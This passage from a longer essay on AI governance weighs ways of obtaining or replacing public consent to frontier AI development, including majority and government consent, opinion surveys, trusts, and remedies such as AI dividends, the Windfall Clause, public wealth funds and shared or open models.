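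In Cohen's example, Infirm could use his veto to get an even split because he bargained with only one person. A developer facing billions of vetoes could not pay everyone what the last person could demand. It also couldn't easily tell someone holding out for more money from someone with a sincere objection, since both refuse. Compulsory purchase would stop people from holding out, but it would also override sincere objections.

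Who benefits from a unanimity rule depends on what happens without agreement. If developers need everyone's consent to train a model, any one person can stop them, whereas requiring everyone's consent to change the present arrangements lets any one developer preserve them.

### Majority vote

Locke thought it impractical to require everyone's consent, whether for gathering acorns or for making political decisions. In the *Second Treatise*, he wrote that unanimous political consent is "next to impossible" to obtain, if only because illness and business keep people away from assemblies. He concluded that the majority must decide for everyone. The best defence of majority rule is that it gives each person's opinion equal weight. If a change needs more than a simple majority, a minority can keep arrangements that most people reject.

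But Locke's majority could bind people only because each of them had first agreed to join the political community, and humanity has never formed one. A vote also can't settle who may vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in it. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. A majority of them could perhaps authorise a developer to impose risks on Americans, but it is hard to see how they could authorise it to impose the same risks on Kenyans.

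The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a vote on it. He accepted that this would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. Such a wide vote would be odd for a local decision like a bus route, but it is less odd for a technology that could endanger people everywhere. However, even a worldwide majority could treat a minority badly. If a proposal gave 51% of people slightly cheaper services and took away the livelihoods of the other 49%, it would pass. Constitutions protect some rights from majority votes for this reason.

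### Consent by governments

Governments can consent for their citizens without a world vote, as they did for the seabed. They can study a proposal, bargain over it and enforce what they sign, and in a democracy voters can remove them afterwards.

*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust was highest in India and lowest in Greece. The interviews outside the United States covered 28,333 adults between January and April 2025, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

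People trusted the two governments with the most power over leading AI developers less than they trusted the European Union. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, compared with 53% for the European Union. Trusting a government to regulate well is also different from authorising it to consent on their behalf, just as a patient may trust a surgeon completely and still expect her to ask before operating.

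The main objection to consent by governments is that some don't answer to their people. In *Property Rights and the Resource Curse* (2008), the philosopher Leif Wenar asked when a people can have authorised a regime to sell their country's oil. He argued that, at a minimum, they must be able to find out about the sale and stop it without facing severe consequences, and the regime must not subject them to extreme manipulation. A government that jails its critics fails this test for an AI agreement as clearly as it does for an oil sale.

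Such a government might still negotiate well and get its people cheap access or a share of the gains. They would then benefit without having consented, like a child whose guardian makes a good bargain for her. Refusing to deal with the government would uphold the principle of consent but could leave its people with nothing.

### Consent through use

Most people who use AI had to accept a developer's terms to open an account. Locke would probably have called this tacit consent. He thought that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a government's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws while there. The best defence of applying this idea to AI is that users get something they value and can stop at any time.

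David Hume replied to Locke in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He imagined a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Nobody would say the man freely consents to the captain's authority by staying on board. Hume thought a poor peasant who knew no foreign language and lived from day to day on his wages was in much the same position in his own country.

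Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can close her account, so she is not trapped like the man on Hume's ship. But avoiding AI altogether is becoming harder. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, point out that Locke's argument assumes a workable right to leave. They think people lose this right when they need AI-run systems to file taxes, prove their identity or claim welfare.

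Even users who can leave a service have agreed only to its terms, and people who never use AI haven't agreed to any. A subscriber who accepts the rules on refunds has not agreed that the company may keep its model's weights secret or expose her neighbours to danger.

Using AI is poor evidence of consent, because many people use it while disliking where it is heading. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes an online dialogue in 2026 with 1,041 people in 64 countries. Of these, 72% said that AI had noticeably or profoundly improved their daily lives, but 60% expected it to reduce the availability of good jobs. The participants don't represent the world, since the organisers recruited them online and two thirds were under 35, but their answers do show that heavy users can have serious objections.

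### What people would accept

Kant avoided the need for actual agreement by asking whether a whole people could agree to a law. Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) what principles people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or place in society. T. M. Scanlon asked in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) what principles nobody could reasonably reject. Under these tests, hold-outs' refusals don't count because they are unreasonable, and people who cannot be consulted can still be taken into account.

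Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious patient who would presumably want to live, because they can't ask him. If he wakes up and refuses further treatment, they have to stop. Developers can't give the same reason for relying on hypothetical consent, since they could ask most of the people they exclude.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, an owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Many people who posted answers on internet forums in 2010 would probably have let a company train AI on those answers for nothing, but that doesn't show they agree to it now. Nozick also denied that imagined agreement permits anyone to impose an arrangement on real people.

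Hypothetical consent works better as a test of whether terms are fair than as a source of authority. If no reasonable person could accept a developer's terms, the fact that millions of users clicked "agree" is little defence. If the terms pass the test, the developer can claim they are fair, but not that anyone has authorised them.

### Five theories of the social contract

Chung and Schiff compared five classic theories of consent with the way AI is now governed. They focused mainly on AI that governments use, for example in policing or welfare, but most of the difficulties also apply to private developers.

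| Theorist | What counts as consent | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | A founding agreement, then continued obedience | Systems keep changing without any renewed agreement |
| Locke | Joining a society, or using its benefits while free to leave | People often can't opt out |
| Rousseau | Taking part in making the law | Technical systems contain rules that citizens never discussed |
| Rawls | What people would choose without knowing their own position | People lack the information to judge what the systems do |
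| Nozick | Actual voluntary agreement | A company can gain great power without violating anyone's property rights |

Chung and Schiff find that present practice falls short under all five theories, and they recommend combining the theories' strengths. They take from Hobbes the rule that every AI system in public governance should have a named authority legally accountable for it. They take reversible decisions from Locke, citizens' assemblies from Rousseau, tests for unfair effects from Rawls, and practical alternatives for people who don't want to deal with an AI from Nozick.

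These protections would be useful, but the combination has no rule for when the theories conflict. Suppose a citizens' assembly approves a system and one citizen refuses to accept it. Rousseau would hold her to the result, but Nozick would not. Chung and Schiff accept that where people can't realistically opt out, safeguards may have to replace explicit consent. Their scheme would therefore give people a say and some protection, but not a veto.

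### Making public support a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Superintelligence means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures, about one for every 60,000 people in the world.

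The statement would in effect give the public a collective veto over superintelligence. Companies may now build it unless someone stops them, but under the statement they would have to wait until the public supported it. The statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how large a majority counts as "strong" or who would measure support. It also leaves developers free to keep exclusive control of any system short of superintelligence.

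"Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director. He added that the institute had asked and that people found it unacceptable, but the survey it had commissioned covered only American adults, 2,000 in all.

### What the surveys asked

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an online survey conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "Superhuman AI" and a note that its supporters promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. When asked how it should be developed, 64% gave answers that the firm classed as "not bought in". These were the 30% of all respondents who thought nobody should ever develop it and the roughly 34% who first wanted confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% were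 "bought in", favouring normal business processes or the fastest possible development.

Only 5% of respondents chose development "as quickly as possible", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes everyone who was unsure and the roughly 11% who would leave development to normal business.

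Later American surveys also found majorities in favor of caution. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September 2026 opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 86% of adults supported requiring developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

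Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters forced choices between policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. When the alternative was a local data centre without AI-specific rules, 57% would ban it, but only 38% would when it came with safeguards.

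These answers are consistent, since standards were more popular than a ban and a ban was more popular than no rules. But whoever chooses the alternatives can make the same ban look popular or unpopular. In September 2026 Common Dreams reported that more than two thirds of over 1,300 likely voters agreed with a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules. That proposal combined a ban with future standards, so the poll can't show how many of those who agreed wanted the ban for its own sake.

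Americans agree less about who should decide. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, 28% of 1,001 registered voters thought the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The Future of Life Institute found that international scientific organisations were the most popular choice to determine how advanced AI develops, followed closely by national government agencies.

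*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they "would trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. "None of the above" was the most popular answer, and the two kinds of partnership did best among the named institutions. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that respondents trusted none of the options. If so, choosing the most popular institution would put AI under a body that many respondents had rejected.

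All these surveys are American. In its dialogue, the Collective Intelligence Project also asked people outside the United States about sharing the gains. Given a choice of reasons for sharing them, 46% picked AI's basis in shared human knowledge, 32% compensation for lost jobs and 13% payment for personal data. For a global AI wealth fund, 69% preferred a large representative council to a small expert team, but 48% wanted the council's members chosen mainly for expertise, against 34% who preferred elections.

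A poll measures opinion but doesn't give anyone authority. Even if all 2,000 respondents in 2025 had said that nobody should ever build superhuman AI, companies could have carried on. A favourable poll would have been just as weak a basis for permission, because the people who weren't interviewed hadn't chosen the respondents to speak for them.

### Public deliberation

People may also change their minds after discussing a subject. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry invited 447 citizens, chosen by a text-message lottery to reflect the population, to deliberate online about scams using deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries). Stanger reports that support for forcing platforms to disclose how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content, and the government wrote the participants'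 concerns into law within months.

The participants had real influence, but parliament still decided. They were considering how platforms should handle scams, and a developer could follow all their recommendations without giving up control of its models.

Developers have asked the public about even narrower matters. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results. Participants could reject a rule, but they had no vote on whether to build the chatbot, who should own it or whether Anthropic should use their rules in its products. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the principles for its commercial models.

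In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked such differences on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Mushkani and colleagues apply the ladder to AI and conclude that developers usually leave users at "informing" or "consultation" at best. Consultation can improve a decision, but people notice when it gives them no power. In a later dialogue with 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 48.7% saw the belief that their view would change nothing as a main obstacle to having a say in community decisions.

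### Trustees and foundations

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are supposed to look after the interests of people who own no shares. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI even declares a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, which is a duty to put humanity's interests before its own.

These arrangements have a reasonable defence. Beneficiaries often don't choose the people who act for them. If an aunt leaves money to a child, she chooses the trustee, and the child may be better off with a trustee who doesn't need the child's approval. A trustee with no financial stake in a developer can oppose a dangerous but profitable release, and can consider people who won't be born for decades, whom politicians have little electoral reason to help.

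Unlike humanity, the child can eventually ask a court to remove a trustee who misuses her money. Under the plan Anthropic announced in 2023, its trust has a stated purpose but no named beneficiaries who could enforce it, and the trustees elect their own successors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise OpenAI's foundation and can object from outside the company, but they answer to voters in those two states.

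In November 2023, employees and an investor overruled such a body at OpenAI. The non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days, Altman was returning and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The people to whom the board owed its main duty took no part in the dismissal or its reversal.

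Stanger draws a similar lesson from Facebook's Oversight Board. The company set up the board in 2020 to review decisions about what users may post, and the board has received more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's fact-checking programme and rewrote its speech rules without consulting or warning the board. Stanger argues that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review.

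Anthropic's trust is a more serious check on the company because it elects most of the directors, but the public didn't choose the trustees as its representatives. The trustees might protect the excluded very well, but the excluded couldn't replace them if they didn't.

### People who cannot answer

Nearly a third of the world's people are under 18. Parents usually consent for young children, for example to medical treatment, and courts can intervene if parents put a child in serious danger. But parents may have interests of their own. A father whose pension depends on AI shares might accept a risk that his daughter would have to live with for 70 years. Older children can have opinions worth hearing long before they can vote.

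People who don't yet exist can't consent to anything, and the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large decisions affect which people will exist. Some future people might exist only because of a technology that their ancestors never agreed to. They can't consent to either developing the technology or stopping it, so whoever decides can only try to protect their interests.

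Some governments have appointed officials to represent the interests of future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint, advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider long-term effects, and can criticise a decision but can't block it.

Another way to respect future people is to avoid making decisions permanent, which also partly answers Filmer's point about new births. Stanger describes a small AI system that a county historical society might run for its archive, under a charter that lapses after three years unless the society's board renews it, so the next board would have to decide for itself. But renewal can't undo permanent harm to later generations, so the case for asking widely before acting is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible.

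People whose governments don't represent them can give or refuse consent themselves, if anyone can reach them safely. Before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, organisers of a Global Assembly recruited 100 people from around the world through a lottery of locations weighted by population. Participants did not need their governments to nominate them, and they agreed on a declaration for the summit, though the governments there had no duty to act on it. A similar assembly could discuss frontier AI, but people who fear punishment at home might not speak freely.

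## Choosing a remedy where consent is missing

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers the standard terms for distinguishing a veto from compulsory purchase. Under a property rule, nobody may take a right unless its holder agrees to sell it at the price offered. Under a liability rule, anyone may take the right by paying a price the state sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Some rights are inalienable, which means their holders may not sell them.

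A veto over frontier AI would be a property rule. A right to payment in exchange for exclusive control would be a liability rule. Calabresi and Melamed also asked which side should hold the right to begin with. They used the example of a polluter and his neighbour and arrived at four possible rules, each of which has a counterpart for AI:

| Rule | Polluter and neighbour | Developers and the excluded |
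|---|---|---|
| Permission | He may pollute only if the neighbour agrees | Developers may keep exclusive control only if the excluded agree |
| Payment | He may pollute but must pay for the damage | Developers may keep control but must pay the excluded |
| Freedom to act | He may pollute unless the neighbour pays him to stop | Developers keep control unless others buy access or a stake |
| Buy-out | The neighbour may stop him but must compensate him | The public may take control but must compensate developers |

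At present developers are mostly free to act without permission. The usual reason for requiring payment instead of permission is the cost of bargaining, which can become prohibitive when some sellers hold out. Buyers can also obstruct a deal. In another of their examples, a town wants to build a park on land worth $8 million to its 1,000 owners. The park is worth $100 to each of 100,000 townspeople, or $10 million in all. Even if the owners agree to sell for $8 million, some townspeople will say the park is worth nothing to them and leave the others to pay. A tax prevents this, but only where a government can collect it from everyone who benefits.

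A court can also get the price wrong. Suppose an owner says his plot is worth $12,000 to him, but his neighbours have sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be bluffing or he may love the place, and the court will usually award him the market price either way. Lost income is easier to price, so payment suits people who complain that they lack a share of the gains. A say in decisions has no market price, and democracies keep it that way by forbidding people to sell their votes. Someone who buys votes gains power over everybody, including those who refused to sell. If a developer paid some of the excluded to give up their say, it would likewise gain power over the rest. People who lack a say therefore need a remedy that changes who decides.

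### Taxes paid out as a dividend

Paine wanted landowners to compensate everyone else in cash, and Alaska has done something similar with oil since 1982. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and certain other mineral income to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund buys shares, bonds and property around the world, and legislators may not spend the principal. Each year the state pays out part of the fund's earnings in equal amounts to all residents, including children, who lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay. The state had originally planned to pay people $50 for each year they had lived there since 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down, and the first dividend was $1,000 for everyone.

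The dividend depends on politics as well as on oil. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. The 2025 dividend was again $1,000, worth about 30% of the first one after inflation. But Alaskans can vote for legislators who promise larger dividends, which gives their share some protection.

AI would be harder to tax this way. Alaska owns the ground under its largest oilfield and collects royalties as a landlord, but no government owns the leading AI developers. In the blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. This is a good objection to calling an AI tax a royalty, but it doesn't show that governments have no right to tax AI companies, since they tax many things they have never owned.

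The amounts available to share are small so far. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, and OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion. A tenth of the combined $118 billion, divided among 8.3 billion people, would be $1.42 each per year, enough for about two days of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription. A tax on profits would raise even less, because the companies' spending has equaled most of their revenue or exceeded it.

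Suppose instead that AI profits one day equalled 5% of world output, though nobody knows whether this will happen. With world output at about $120 trillion, the profits would be $6 trillion, and a tenth of that, shared equally, would give each person $72 a year. The same money could do much more if it all went to the one person in ten who, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report, lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. Each would get about $720 a year, raising their incomes by at least two thirds.

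People in other countries would probably receive none of the money, because governments pay dividends to their own residents. If the United States collected the whole $600 billion and shared it among Americans, each would get about $1,750 and the other 96% of humanity would get nothing. Other countries can tax what companies sell within their borders, as France has done with some digital services since 2019. But a country whose people spend little on AI would raise little, and companies might pass the tax on to customers there.

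### The Windfall Clause

A private promise could send money across borders without waiting for governments to agree. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers sign a binding commitment to give away part of any extremely large profits, before any of them had a serious prospect of earning them. The rate would rise in steps, like an income tax, as a firm's profits grew relative to world output. In their example, a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits.

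Each firm's payment depends on its own profits, so the number of firms matters a great deal. The table applies the schedule to the hypothetical $6 trillion, earned either by one firm or by five equal ones:

| Part of the firm's profits, as a percentage of world output | Rate | One firm earning $6 trillion owes | Each of five firms earning $1.2 trillion owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |
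| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $960 billion | Nothing |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |

The single firm would owe about $971 billion, or $117 for each person in the world, while the five firms would together owe $54 billion, or $6.50 for each person, on the same total profit. The schedule addresses one company becoming enormously rich, but it would do little about a small group of companies that became rich together. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing today, because payments begin only when a firm's yearly profit passes 0.1% of world output, or about $120 billion.

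O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to sign early, while the promise was cheap. They estimated that it would cost a firm with a 1% chance of such profits about $650 million in present value, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their figure looks low, since their 10% discount rate gives roughly $1 billion, but either sum is modest for a large company. They also argued that American law would allow the promise because courts judge a company's decision by its expected cost at the time. They compared the promise to the share options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small, and that later brought him more than $5 billion. By the same reasoning, directors would find the promise harder to justify to shareholders as vast profits become more likely.

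*Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on the phrase's different meanings, treats the clause as a middle course in case taxes fall short. Furendal expects it to remain "an empty promise", because companies have retreated from their earlier ideals. OpenAI's history partly supports his view. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, and the non-profit took shares instead. A contract that outsiders could enforce would be harder to drop, but companies would have to choose to join, as with the Cali Fund.

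O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and would let firms reduce their payments if taxes were already heavy. They want whoever distributes the money to be accountable and have public legitimacy, but they leave the choice of distributors to later research. The clause could reach people not covered by any national dividend, but it would give them no say in how a developer behaves or, as it stands, in how the money is spent.

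### Public wealth funds

A government could take shares in AI companies instead of taxing their profits. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders, an independent US senator, argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and so must benefit humanity. In June 2026 he introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Newsday reports that, by his estimate, this would create a fund of nearly $7 trillion, which an independent commission would oversee. The bill is also meant to provide money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

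The Center Square reports that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. That would total about $340 billion, or 5% of the fund. Alaska's legislature draws on its fund at a similar rate, but Alaska has spread its money across thousands of investments. If the AI companies lost half their market value, a 5% payout would fall to about $500 a person. If the knowledge behind AI belongs to humanity, as Sanders argues, Kenyans have as good a claim to the dividend as Americans do, but his bill would pay them nothing. Foreigners who own shares in these companies, including through their pensions, would lose part of their stake.

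A fund could give people some control over AI companies as well as a share of the gains, if its stock carries votes. *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reports that a seven-member commission would hold voting shares under the bill. But at Anthropic, a fund that held half of the ordinary Class A shares would have only about a quarter of the general vote, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would still elect most of the board. Congress would have to override that structure to give the public control in proportion to its stock.

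The idea has supporters beyond Sanders. A survey found that 69% of Americans supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The British MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build AI as well as share the wealth (Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*). The policy ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) include a Public Wealth Fund for "every citizen—including those not invested in financial markets", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

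A company's support for such a fund may be self-interested. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. A government that owns half of a developer has a financial reason to regulate it lightly, because a safety rule that reduced the company's value by $10 billion would cost the public fund $5 billion. Writing about government stakes in general, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends". A public stake could well make citizens take more interest in how a company behaves, but people who rely on its dividend may also be reluctant to see the company slowed down. Norway limits a similar conflict by investing its oil fund entirely abroad.

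Critics quoted by The Center Square say that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. Investors might also stay away. For example, a venture might cost $10 billion and have a 20% chance of being worth $75 billion and an 80% chance of being worth nothing. Its expected value is $15 billion, so investors who can spread their risks will fund it. If they expect the state to take half of any success, its expected value to them falls to $7.5 billion, and they won't fund it. A one-time tax can't discourage spending that has already happened, but few investors would trust a government to impose it only once.

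The state can avoid this problem by paying half the cost at the start. Private investors would then put in $5 billion for a stake worth $7.5 billion on average, the same rate of return as before. Norway does this in many of its oil and gas fields, where the state pays a share of the costs and receives the same share of the income. Taxpayers would also bear half the losses, and in this example would lose their whole $5 billion four times out of five. If officials could tell rent from the reward for taking a risk, a tax on rent alone would put off fewer investors without exposing taxpayers to those losses.

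### Open global investment

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "open global investment", in which people and governments worldwide could buy shares in the companies that develop the most advanced AI. The companies would operate under safety rules set by their home government, which would promise not to seize them or force out foreign shareholders. Some shares could carry more votes than others, and a cap could limit any one foreign country's ownership to perhaps 20%.

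Bostrom compares this with a nationalised American project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in the project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. On these figures, a stock market would spread ownership a little more evenly than a national project in which all Americans had equal stakes.

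Both figures describe extreme inequality, and people without savings get nothing directly under either arrangement. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them, and that taxes on the companies would pay for public services. But someone who buys a share at the market price has paid for her part of the gains, so if she was owed compensation, she still hasn't received it.

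Bostrom would also have the home government promise investors that it won't nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes. That would reassure a pension fund in Seoul, but it would also prevent Sanders's stock tax. He defends the model mainly on the grounds that the people now in power might accept it. That is a real advantage, since the model needs no treaty and the companies already sell shares. The model would give foreign shareholders votes too, but in proportion to their money, and only where founders haven't kept most of the votes.

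### Building AI together

Countries could also gain a voice by building frontier models of their own. Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and chips, but not enough to reach the frontier alone. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. Members would contribute money, computing power or staff and receive licences to the resulting models. The partnership would run a few main sites and link computing centres elsewhere. The European Union already plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027.

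This remedy takes nothing from existing developers, so it doesn't need their consent or a theory of what they owe. It gives member governments a say in what to build, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold a model. But countries outside the partnership would remain excluded unless the members chose to share the model. Members have a reason not to share it freely, because a government that can get the model without paying may decide not to join.

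The partnership would also depend on American chips, which the United States could refuse to export, and it would have to make decisions quickly. Abecassis and colleagues want governments to oversee the project while its managers run it day to day, because long searches for consensus have held up some earlier joint projects. This arrangement would help the partnership compete, but it would give each government less influence over particular models.

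People can run shared resources without a government or a company in charge. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gets the full benefit of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many communities that had avoided this for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter.

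*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's findings to data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. Ostrom observed that lasting commons have clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions and members who can help change those rules. They also have monitoring to catch cheating, inexpensive ways to settle disputes and penalties that start mild. Some AI projects already work partly this way. Members of a data cooperative jointly decide how others may use their data. In BigScience, more than 1,000 researchers trained a large language model on a French public supercomputer and released it under an open licence in 2022.

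Such a commons gives its members a say in decisions but no veto, which is close to what the arguments for consent can support. But Ostrom's commons also exclude people. In Törbel, a stranger who bought land in the village gained no right to the common pasture. Frontier AI affects nearly everyone, so its commons would have to either admit billions of members or exclude most of the people affected. Garrido-Merchán also warns of free-riding, "openwashing" (calling a system open while holding back important parts of it) and a shortage of computing power. The shortage is probably the most serious problem, because members can collect data and write software in their spare time but can't supply a computing cluster that costs $20 billion.

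### Open release and guaranteed access

Openly releasing a model's weights would weaken the developer's control more than any dividend would, because the developer could no longer cut people off or raise the price. The excluded would get no share of the profits, though the release might reduce both those profits and the prices people pay. Those with the most chips would still gain the most.

The main objection to publishing a model's weights is that criminals could use them too, and nobody could recall them. One reply is that a law could require developers to publish the weights only when they retire the model, much as an invention becomes free to use when its patent expires. By then, software companies would have fixed many of the flaws the model could find. But hospitals often run old software for years, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous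 after its developer retired it. Any such law would need exceptions, and somebody other than the developer should decide when they apply.

Guaranteed access avoids much of this risk. Developers would have to serve everyone on equal terms, as telephone companies often must, but could still refuse a user they caught planning an attack. Governments could also provide what Furendal calls "public options", AI products offered to everyone at a reasonable fixed price. Buying every person in the world a subscription at the advertised $20 a month would cost $2 trillion a year, about seventeen times Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue. A free service for everyone would therefore have to be much cheaper to run or more limited.

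People without electricity or internet access would need those first. Dennis and colleagues recommend funding digital infrastructure and AI applications that serve development goals now, because these carry little risk, while countries discuss more ambitious schemes. They also say the market might spread access anyway. That may well be right for people with phones, to whom free access to a chatbot is probably already worth more than $1.42 a year. But a company can easily withdraw access it chooses to give, and an order from its own government may override even a legal guarantee. The June 2026 directive would have overridden any ordinary contract with a foreign customer.

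### Whether the public needs to own AI

Furendal thinks fair compensation doesn't require public ownership, but he sees a political advantage in it. Many people resent taxes as a seizure of what they have earned but accept that an owner may collect dividends. Under public ownership, a worker who lost her job to AI could receive money as part-owner of the technology that replaced her. This may make payments more popular, but it doesn't strengthen the claim to compensation.

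Furendal's better argument for ownership is about power. Rich companies can lobby for weaker rules, but they can also influence a government without asking for anything. For example, politicians in a region that needs jobs may offer tax breaks because they fear a company will build elsewhere. Sharing out profits leaves this power in place, and a company that becomes powerful enough could get the tax that funds the dividend repealed. Furendal therefore thinks the public may need a say inside the companies, which it could get through board seats for citizens' groups, public funds that buy shares or, most drastically, nationalisation.

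The danger he describes is real, but governments can also reduce it by breaking up a dominant company, limiting political spending or agreeing with other countries on minimum taxes. He replies that powerful companies could undermine such laws. The same companies could also undermine a law that made the public part-owners, so his argument is mainly a reason to act early, whichever remedy a country chooses.

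Furendal also answers the worry that collective ownership would slow innovation. He points out that private developers rely on publicly funded research, and that many engineers want to work on hard problems as well as earn high salaries, so a project on the scale of the Apollo programme might attract them. He adds that voters should be able to decide how fast AI develops, and that some may think it wasteful for several companies to build nearly identical models. The Apollo programme shows that a government can reach a difficult goal when it is willing to spend enough, but it is weaker evidence that a public developer would keep improving a product for a billion users after the first success.

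The most serious objection to state ownership is that it could put frontier AI under a government that also controls the police and the army. Furendal acknowledges that if the state is undemocratic, a small elite can abuse "collective" ownership. Even in a democracy, nationalising the Silicon Valley companies might empower Americans but would leave most of the world's people without influence. One answer is that private ownership doesn't protect them either, since the American government shut out foreign users in June 2026 without owning any shares. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to want those users back and could object in public, whereas a state-owned developer would have had to object to its own owner.
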